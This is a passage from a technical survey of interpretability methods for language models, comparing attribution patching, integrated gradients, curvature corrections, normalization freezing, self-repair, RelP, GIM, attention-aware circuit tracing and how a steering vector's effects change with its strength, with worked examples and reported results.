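*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) divides the path into S equal intervals and takes the gradient at the middle of each, which makes the error shrink as 1/S² instead of the 1/S that comes from using the ends. On the saturated head, eight midpoint gradients give −0.882 against the true −0.878, while four HVP sub-steps, which take the same eight backward passes, gave −0.949. The midpoint rule's error bound is L₃‖δ‖³/(24S²), a quarter of the HVP bound for the same number of sub-steps, with half the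 backward passes. Second derivatives therefore have no theoretical advantage over first derivatives taken at midpoints. When Zhang and Wang tested both methods with ten backward passes per head, the methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the HVP method won the other two by a third of a percentage point or less.

Their results also contain an error that curvature doesn't explain. With enough points, integrating along one head's path must give that head's exact effect. Yet for IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. For factual recall, ten-point integrated gradients and five HVP sub-steps left almost identical errors in each of three models: 63.9% and 64.4% in Pythia-410M, 40.6% and 40.7% in Gemma-2-2B, and 32.0% and 32.1% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two methods seem to have converged on the same wrong value. The path may bend too sharply for either method to capture.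 Or the estimates and the exact patches may measure slightly different interventions (target mismatch). In that case, much of the 56.9% error left in Gemma-2-9B isn't finite-step error either, and more sub-steps won't remove it.

Following each head's path separately also takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching of every head takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Integrated gradients for single heads is therefore useful as a check on theory, but it doesn't save time over exact patching.

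### Moving every component at once

Integrated gradients takes little compute if all components move together. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced a method that does this, EAP-IG, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. It scores each edge by multiplying the difference in the edge's activation between the two prompts by the average gradient over the blends. Five blends take five forward and backward passes for the whole network, and three would have been enough in the paper's tests. The method also works with KL divergence as the metric, because the gradient of KL divergence is zero only at the unpatched prompt.

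Hanna and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness as how much of the model's performance remains when every edge outside the circuit takes its value from the contrast prompt. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching, and sometimes much more faithful. For subject-verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, partly because the method's score for the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP was too low.

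Surprisingly, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG was hardly any better than plain EAP at estimating the effect of a single exact patch. Its average error was about as large, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. However, its scores correlated better with the exact scores, and it picked out more of the top 50 or so edges. As with Syed and colleagues' circuits, getting a few crucial edges right mattered more than overall accuracy.

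Part of the reason is that EAP-IG moves all components together, so an edge's score includes its interactions with everything else that is moving, while a patch changes one component and leaves the rest to respond. Even an exact patch doesn't isolate a component completely, because its effect depends on the states of other components, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows. *FlyHack* (2026) tested the importance of matching the path to the intervention in a visual model built from a map of biological neurons. Attribution ranked the important connections highly with any of the baselines, but the sizes of its estimates were meaningful only for the intervention that the path matched.

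A simple variant averages two gradients, one from each prompt. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG beat it on only one of the six tasks. In the saturated head, averaging the two end slopes gives −0.430, about half the true change. An HVP also takes two backward passes, but its estimate of −0.098 is much less accurate. If the gap goes from 6 to −6, however, the softmax is flat at both ends, so the average misses most of the change.

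### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang concluded that most of the error arises downstream, while Kramár and colleagues found saturated softmaxes right after the patched components. These findings can both be right because the two studies patched different kinds of component. Kramár and colleagues patched queries and keys, which feed directly into a head's softmax. Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs, which the model computes after that softmax, so a head's own softmax couldn't have contributed to their errors.

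In Zhang and Wang's own measurements, much of attribution patching's error on MLP neurons seems to come from the neuron's nonlinear function, f. An exact patch has the same effect whether it is applied before or after f. But attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% before f and 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. The downstream network is the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from f. An HVP lowered the 35.2% error to 11.7%, but linearizing after f, as Kramár and colleagues do, is still more accurate and needs no extra computation.

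Zhang and Wang's main argument against local causes is that f″(z), the curvature of a neuron's own function at its input z, had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of M. If h = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M′(h)·f″(z) + M″(h)·f′(z)²

In the total curvature, the local curvature f″(z) is multiplied by M′(h), the neuron's influence on the metric, which can differ greatly between neurons. f″(z) alone could therefore correlate weakly with the total even if the local term, M′(h)f″(z), accounted for most of it. When the patched component feeds directly into a nonlinear function, it makes more sense to recompute that function exactly, as AtP\* does with the softmax, and to use curvature corrections for the computation after it.

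### When an exact patch is cheaper

An HVP for one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact patch takes one forward pass and has no error. A curvature correction can save time only if one HVP serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by putting every component's displacement into the same product and reading off each component's share. For component i, that share is

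½δᵢᵀ(Hᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ)

where j runs over the other components. Only the Hᵢᵢ part belongs to a patch of component i alone. The sum describes interactions with patches that nobody is making.

These interactions can be large. For IOI in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio of the root sum of squares of a head's interaction terms to the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. The interactions may partly cancel in any given product, but a researcher can't assume they will.

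Zhang and colleagues also timed the alternatives on the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. They applied the HVP corrections separately to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. Errors are summed over the layer and expressed as a share of the total true effect.

| Method | IOI error | IOI seconds per layer | Factual recall error | Factual recall seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
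| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One HVP correction | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five HVP sub-steps | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches of every neuron | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with five sub-steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. On another model, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because patches can run in batches and the Hessian-vector products ran one at a time. Even replacing the largest estimates with exact values removed little of the total error, because most of it was spread over thousands of unchecked neurons.

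### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues' method, GUIDED-AP, uses exact patches on some neurons to correct the estimates for neurons it doesn't patch. It relies on many errors on a prompt having the same sign. For each layer, it makes 256 exact patches. It uses 64 of them on a sample drawn evenly from neurons with small, medium and large estimates. It then adds the median error in that sample to every estimate it hasn't checked, and uses the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

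Suppose the errors in a sample of five neurons are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90. Adding the median, 0.03, to the estimates for similar neurons nearly removes their typical error. Adding the mean, 0.204, would make most of those estimates much worse. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the total error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it for IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

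On Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than the error from spending the same time on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. This helps with claims about magnitude, such as how much a whole layer contributes, but does little to find missed components. GUIDED-AP adds the same number to every unchecked estimate, which leaves their order unchanged, so a saturated neuron with an estimate near zero keeps its place in the ranking of unchecked components.

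Errors also recur across prompts, so GUIDED-AP can learn a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged each head's errors, and added that average to the head's mean estimate on 100 new prompts. For factual recall, this lowered the error in the heads' average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact patches on the new prompts. The 1,600 patches covered less than a fifth of the heads, and the rest kept their uncorrected estimates. Averaging the exact effects from the same patches gave errors 6 to 15 times larger than the learned correction did. The gradient estimates evidently contain a lot of information, and correcting them is easier than replacing them.

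The same procedure made the averages for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B 52% worse. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues had patched heads on the prompts where their estimates were large, and they suspect the errors there weren't typical. Patching each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid that bias, but more of the patches would go to heads with little effect. Where the corrections did help, they were worth the extra computation only in analyses of at least roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, exact patches were a better use of the time.

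## Holding normalization and attention fixed

Attribution patching uses a network's full gradient, including through every normalization and softmax. Other methods deliberately leave out part of this gradient by holding normalization fixed, and some hold the attention weights fixed too. The contributions of the model's components then add up to its output, but they can differ a lot from the effect of changing a component.

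### Why contributions add up when the divisor is fixed

The two common forms of normalization are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/σ

where σ is the divisor (the standard deviation or the root mean square), μ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that neighboring layers can absorb everything except the division by σ, which is the only nonlinear step.

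Suppose the final residual stream is the sum of n component outputs, c₁ to cₙ, and a token's logit is the dot product of the normalized stream with a vector w. Then, apart from a constant,

logit = w·c₁/σ + w·c₂/σ + … + w·cₙ/σ

Direct logit attribution uses each of these terms as one component's score. It takes a single forward pass, and the scores add up exactly to the logit. The scores cover only direct effects, and they stop being exact once someone changes a component, because σ depends on every component.

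For example, let component A be (3, 0) and component B be (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5. We divide the sum by its length and read the first coordinate, 0.6.

| Change | True effect | Frozen divisor | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | −0.600 | −0.600 | −0.384 |
| Remove B | +0.400 | 0 | +0.384 |
| Shrink A by 1% | −0.00386 | −0.00600 | −0.00384 |

The gradient predicts the effect of the 1% change almost exactly, as a tangent should, while freezing the divisor overstates that effect by more than half. Freezing the divisor also misses the entire effect of removing B. B adds nothing to the first coordinate, but it makes the sum longer, which increases the divisor and lowers the output.

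Freezing the divisor gives the exact effect of removing A only because A supplies the entire first coordinate, so the output without A is zero whatever the divisor is. If A supplied 2 of the 3 units and another component supplied the third, removing A would change the output by −0.357, but freezing the divisor would give −0.4.

With the divisor frozen, A contributes 0.6 and B contributes 0, which add up to the whole output. The gradient's predictions for removing A and B add up to zero, as they would for any set of components that sum to the stream, because multiplying the whole stream by a constant leaves the normalized output unchanged. The gradient therefore can't be used to divide the output among the components. Freezing the divisor makes that division possible, but it doesn't reliably predict what a change would do.

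### The error in direct logit attribution

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how far direct logit attribution is from the true direct effect. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, renormalized the result, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They left the outputs of later layers unchanged, so only LayerNorm's divisor could cause a discrepancy. Over 1,000 texts, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect, with a 95% interval of 30% to 66%. This is a ratio of averages, so it doesn't mean that a typical head's score is off by half.

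A formula from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, shows how the errors can get so large. If a change to a head moves the divisor from S to S′ and nothing else in the model responds, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect under the old divisor. The first term rescales everything that was already in the stream. In the example above, removing B shrinks the divisor from 5 to 3, so the first term is (5/3 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.4 and the second is zero.

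One head usually supplies only a small part of a logit, so a slight change in the divisor can affect the logit as much as losing the head's direct contribution. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The formula gives a change of 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, about half the loss that direct logit attribution predicts. If S/S′ were 1.05, the change would be 0.60 − 0.525 = +0.075, so removing the head would raise the correct token's logit even though the head supports that token. Rushing and Nanda observed such an increase in Pythia-160M when they replaced the output of a last-layer head with zeros.

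The first term is proportional to the metric the researcher measures. If that metric is the difference between two logits, the term scales with the difference, which may be much smaller than either logit. The 49% figure is for single logits, so it may not apply to the logit differences that many circuit studies use.

Some components work mainly by changing the divisor, as B does. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", which write large vectors that shift all the logits by about the same amount. These neurons have little direct effect on which token is most likely, but they increase the divisor, which shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the model less certain. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the inputs to three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their average values, the model's loss increased. In a version without LayerNorm, the same change had no effect.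 An analysis with a frozen divisor would therefore miss how these neurons affect the model's certainty.

### Self-repair

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros, an average or a value from another text. The rest of the model often compensates, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do. Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair as Δlogit − ΔDE, the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. For example, if ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

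"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text and repeated the test on other models. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the ablation, which is called self-repair. This compensation was usually incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens. For the same head, the model restored almost none of the lost effect on some tokens and more than all of it on others.

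Ablating the last layer's heads in Pythia-160M produced self-repair, even though only the final normalization comes after them. Rushing and Nanda had expected attention heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the compensating. The output of a head that supports the correct token often points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream and reduces the normalization's divisor. For one such head, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with output from another text, and in every case when it was replaced with zero.

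Across many layers, they estimate that the divisor makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% when calculating it, and counting negative shares as zero tends to raise the average.

Later neurons account for another part of self-repair. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of x because it counts only what the head itself adds to the logit, while exact ablation gives it 0.3x. Only the ablation score is relevant to whether deleting the head would disable a behavior.

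Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm during an ablation, or replacing the head's output with something other than zeros, to keep the model closer to its normal states. Freezing removes compensation that is only a side effect of LayerNorm's rescaling. But the ablated model then uses the divisor from the original run instead of computing its own, so the result no longer predicts exactly what the model would do without the head.

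### Models without LayerNorm

A model with no LayerNorm has no divisor to freeze. Heimersheim made such a model from GPT-2 Small by replacing each divisor with a constant, its average over several texts. This changes the model more than freezing each divisor at its own value on each prompt, which leaves the output unchanged. Replacing all the divisors at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing them gradually while fine-tuning worked after about 500 million tokens of training.

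Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that kept the scale of the residual stream similar across token positions. In their version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, the error of direct logit attribution was exactly zero. The error was 58% in a control model that they fine-tuned for just as long with LayerNorm in place, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the zero error.

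Removing LayerNorm didn't clearly make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 IOI prompts, patching the residual stream before each layer, where Nanda had blamed normalization for much of the error. The average difference per layer (error in the control minus error in the model without LayerNorm) was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. At least in GPT-2 Small, most of the error at these points probably comes from other nonlinearities, such as softmax and the MLPs.

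Removing LayerNorm also makes the models worse. On a filtered dataset, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm, and longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. The models also became overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. On unfiltered text, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because of extreme failures on a few sequences, but its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09.

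These models are useful for studying a transformer whose direct effects add up exactly, but conclusions about them may not hold for the original models, as the inactive confidence neurons show.

### RelP's rules for the backward pass

Two other methods, RelP and GIM, leave the model as it is and change how the backward pass treats its nonlinear parts. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. RelP is attribution patching with a modified gradient, and it takes the same number of passes. In the backward pass, RelP

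- treats the normalization divisor as a constant;
- treats the attention weights as constants;
- splits each activation function into its input times a factor, and treats the factor as a constant;
- halves the gradient where the model multiplies two signals that both depend on the same input.

The third rule, RelP's, gives an inexact derivative but can reduce the error when a patch makes a large change. The activation function GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It has a minimum near z = −0.75, where its slope is almost zero. If a patch moves z from −0.75 to 1, the function rises by 1.01, but the gradient predicts a rise of only about 0.001. The rule holds Φ at its starting value of 0.227 and predicts 0.227 × 1.75 = 0.40, which is still too small but much closer. For a small step from −0.75 to −0.65, the rule predicts 0.023, almost ten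 times the true rise of 0.0024.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, while RelP had 0.956. RelP also did much better on the residual stream. This correlation is a poor measure of accuracy on the smaller effects, but attribution patching evidently missed even the large ones.

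RelP improved less on the outputs of attention layers. This may be partly because it holds attention weights constant, so its scores leave out any effect that a component has by changing where later heads attend. If that were a component's only effect, RelP would give it a score of zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, which took several times as much computation.

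### GIM and effects that appear only in combination

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of self-repair inside the softmax. Suppose a head gives three positions scores of 5, 5 and 0, and the positions supply values of 1, 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.997. If we remove either of the first two positions, nearly all of its weight shifts to the other, and the output falls only to 0.993. If we remove both, the output falls to zero.

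The gradient with respect to a score reflects this. If sₖ is the attention weight on position k and gₖ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where z is the output and aⱼ is the score of position j. The first two positions have equal slopes, so their terms cancel. The only remaining term contains the tiny weight of the third position, and the gradient is 0.0017.

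Exactly patching one of the scores would also show almost no effect, and so would the softmax repair in AtP\*, so this small gradient isn't a failure of linearization. Edin and colleagues propose GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which tries to estimate the effect of changing all the interacting scores together. For the backward pass, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax. In the example, the weights become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and the gradient grows more than fivefold.

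GIM also freezes the normalization divisor in the backward pass and halves gradients at multiplications. Edin and colleagues explain the halving with an example in which the input X is 3, the query is 4X and the key is 5X, so the product of query and key is 180. Setting X to zero changes the product by −180, but the gradient predicts −360 because X contributes through both the query and the key. Halving the gradient makes the prediction exact. But halving makes the prediction worse if X falls only from 3 to 2.9. The product then falls by 11.8, while the full gradient predicts a fall of 12 and the halved gradient predicts a fall of 6.

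The temperature is the most novel part of GIM, but it seems to contribute the least. Edin and colleagues switched off each change in turn and used GIM to rank the words in a prompt by how much they drove a prediction. They scored each ranking by how far the prediction fell when they removed the top-ranked words. For Llama-3.2-1B on a question-answering dataset, GIM scored 0.69, compared with 0.36 without the frozen divisor, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.68 without the temperature. The pattern varied between models, and GIM often did better without the frozen divisor for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

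### Better circuits from worse estimates

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. Its CPR score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for edge attribution patching and 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG. A score can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer.

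Zhang and Wang tested how well GIM estimates the effects of patching single attention heads, and it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2, where GIM's error was 41.4% against 44.1%, but even there it recovered fewer of the most important heads. On IOI, the two kinds of test favor opposite methods in each of three models:

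| Model | Error on single heads, attribution patching | Error on single heads, GIM | CPR, edge attribution patching | CPR, GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 54.7% | 1.20 | 2.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 25.7% | 1.29 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 30.6% | 0.85 | 2.54 |

These results are compatible because the tests use different interventions. Patching one head leaves every other component free to compensate, whereas testing a circuit replaces everything outside it at once, including components that would otherwise have compensated for one another. An estimate of joint effects therefore suits circuit tests but overstates many of the effects of patching a single head.

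For the same reason, exact measurements of single edges don't always find the best circuits. On IOI in GPT-2, exact patching had a slightly higher CPR than GIM, 2.30 against 2.24. But in Qwen2.5-0.5B, exact patching scored lower than GIM, with 1.21 against 2.02 on IOI and 0.85 against 2.47 on multiple-choice questions.

GIM's advantage also depends on how the benchmark measures faithfulness. GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG on a second score, CMD, which measures how closely a circuit's performance matches the full model's. CMD ignores the signs of the attributions and uses only their absolute values, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's main strength may be telling helpful components from harmful ones. A circuit made only of helpful components can outperform the full model, but it describes that model poorly because it leaves out the harmful ones.

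GIM assumes that a change always affects all interacting attention scores. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and say that whether to estimate a joint or an individual effect depends on the causal question. If a researcher plans to ablate one head, GIM estimates the wrong quantity (a target mismatch).

### Circuit tracing with frozen attention

Anthropic's circuit tracing freezes both the normalization divisors and the attention weights. It describes a model's computation on one prompt as a graph of features, which are units that researchers can often match to a concept. Ameisen and colleagues obtained the features by training cross-layer transcoders, which substitute for the MLPs, on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

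When these features fully replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On a single prompt, the correction terms make the output match exactly. They would do so for any set of features, so the match is not evidence that these features represent the model's real mechanism.

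The direct influence of feature s on the input to feature t is aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the sum over all linear paths from s to t, including paths through attention heads. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. A graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which account for about 80% of the behavior the full graph explained.

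Changing a feature's activity in the original model tests whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. This agreement supports claims that one feature promotes or suppresses another, but it gives less support to the sizes of the edges.

Freezing attention leaves out why heads attended where they did, so a graph can miss the main step of a computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it chose that word to copy. In a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise has an edge from the letter B to the answer B but doesn't show how the model picked B over the other options.

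Safety researchers would face the same gap when studying why a model refused a request. A graph might show that an attention head carried information from a dangerous word to the refusal, but not whether the head attended to that word because the model had classified the request as harmful.

### Explaining where attention goes

An attention score, before softmax, is the product x_qᵀWx_k, where x_q is the residual stream at the position that receives information, x_k is the stream at the position that supplies it, and W is a fixed matrix for each head. If each stream is a sum of features, the product expands into one term for every pair of features, with one feature from each stream. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) used this decomposition on a small transformer that had learned to make legal moves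 in the board game Othello. They held attention weights constant while tracing the information that heads moved between positions, and then broke down the scores separately.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added such terms to Anthropic's graphs. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", but only where it fed into the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, moving a "correct answer" feature from option B to another option changed the model's answer.

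In these tests, Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get the effect. They suspect self-repair, in which other heads compensated when they changed fewer. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Freezing helps isolate a mechanism here, but it also makes a small intervention look more powerful than it would be in the unaltered model.

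The new terms explain a head's attention scores but not its attention weights. Softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one position mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can find this inhibition only by inspecting the terms at the other positions by hand.

To identify which heads carried each edge, the researchers also replaced the transcoder features with residual stream features at every layer. The effects of these features through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the researchers estimated them with gradients. The new graphs explain part of what frozen attention left out, but their edges may hold only very close to the prompt used to compute them.

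*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which traces why attention heads attend where they do, using neither a replacement model nor activation patching. This avoids the reconstruction errors of substitute features, but a trace made without interventions can't show how the model would respond to a change.

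## How a steering vector's effect changes with its strength

A common way to build a steering vector for a trait such as truthfulness is to take a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on texts that show the trait and on texts that don't, records the residual stream at one layer, and averages it over each group. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, the vector is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Steering then replaces the residual stream h with h + αv, either at every token position or only at the last one. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the difference between the two averages. Some researchers rescale v first, so values of α from different papers often aren't comparable.

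Running a model with a steering vector gives the exact output at that strength, so researchers assume linearity only when they extrapolate to untested cases. A researcher who has tested a vector at strength α = 1 may expect four times the effect at α = 4. One who has tested two vectors separately may expect their combined effect to be the sum of the two. Measuring every case takes little computation for a single vector, but five vectors at ten strengths each make 100,000 combinations.

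### Three tokens

Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with logits of 4, 2 + α and −2 + 2α, where α is the steering strength. Each logit is exactly linear in α, but the probabilities aren't, because softmax exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to one.

| α | First token | Second token | Third token | Second token, predicted from the slope at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.119 |
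| 1 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.432 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.953 |

As the steering strength α increases, the second token's probability rises relative to the first's throughout, but the third's rises relative to both, and beyond α = 3 the second token's probability falls. A linear estimate of that probability from the slope at α = 0 is decent at α = 1, but at α = 8 the estimate is about 0.95 and the true value is 0.018.

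Effects on the probability aren't additive either. A push of 3 raises the second token's probability by 0.457, but a second push of 3, which brings α to 6, returns it to its starting value of 0.119. Adding the two effects would give 1.03, which is impossible for a probability. The same would happen if the two pushes came from different vectors that had the same effect on the logits.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

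*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that this rise and fall is normal in a simplified model. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, so every logit changes linearly with steering strength. Concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another concept. The proof also assumes the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

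Under these assumptions, steering changes the logit of token z by α·M(z), plus a constant that all tokens share and that softmax cancels. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the contexts used for μ₊, minus its average log-probability in those used for μ₋. In the three-token example, M is 0, 1 and 2. Differentiating the softmax gives

dp(z)/dα = p(z)·(M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability therefore rises as long as its M is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average keeps rising too. It passes each intermediate value of M exactly once, and the tokens with that value peak there. Only the tokens with the highest M rise at every strength, and only those with the lowest M always fall.

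Tokens that belong to the target concept peak at higher strengths than all other tokens. Their combined probability never falls as α increases and follows an S-shaped curve. If the second and third tokens in the example both belong to the target concept, their combined probability is 0.121 at α = 0, 0.788 at α = 3 and 0.998 at α = 6. A researcher who tracked only the second token would conclude that steering had stopped working after α = 3, even though the combined probability continues to rise.

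Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived how steering affects cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimize in training. For small α, the loss increases by ½Vα², where V is the variance of M over the tokens, averaged over contexts. The formula has no linear term because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss. A first-order estimate of the increase is therefore zero for every steering vector, just as attribution patching gives zero for every edge when the metric is KL divergence. While the quadratic formula holds, doubling the strength quadruples the increase, so a test at low strength can make a vector look almost free of side effects. The formula becomes less accurate as α grows. In the three-token example, it gives an increase of 0.056 at α = 1, where the true increase is 0.074, and 3.6 at α = 8, where the true increase is 8.9.

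In a real transformer, even the logits stop being linear at large strengths, because normalization limits the length of the stream. For example, suppose the stream is (3, 4), v is (1, 0), and we divide their sum by its length after scaling v by α. The first coordinate starts at 0.6 with a slope of 0.128, so the linear prediction at α = 10 is 1.88. The true value is 0.956, and it stays below 1 at every strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α grows, a transformer's logits approach those it would compute from the normalized v alone, so in the limit the output doesn't depend on the prompt. This happens because the later layers receive normalized inputs, which keeps what they add to the stream bounded while αv keeps growing.

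### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, lying and evil. For each concept, another model wrote 500 texts that expressed it. The comparison texts either expressed the opposite or came from the steered model with an empty prompt.

The predictions about loss held up best. On a million tokens of web text, the loss followed a U-shape around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large strengths. Among the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200, most rose and fell in probability and a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. They generally weren't the ones with the most extreme M, except when the final layer was steered.

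The S-shaped curve for whole concepts appeared in most cases, but there were many exceptions, especially in early layers. The researchers sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at each strength and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the early rise. In other cases, punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

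The original judging prompt accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A high score for "evil" therefore shows only that the model writes words related to evil, not that it behaves maliciously. The tests also mostly confirm the shapes of curves and don't provide a way to calculate the best strength for a real model, so researchers still have to search for it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that makes the concept most present at an acceptable loss.

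### Activation plateaus

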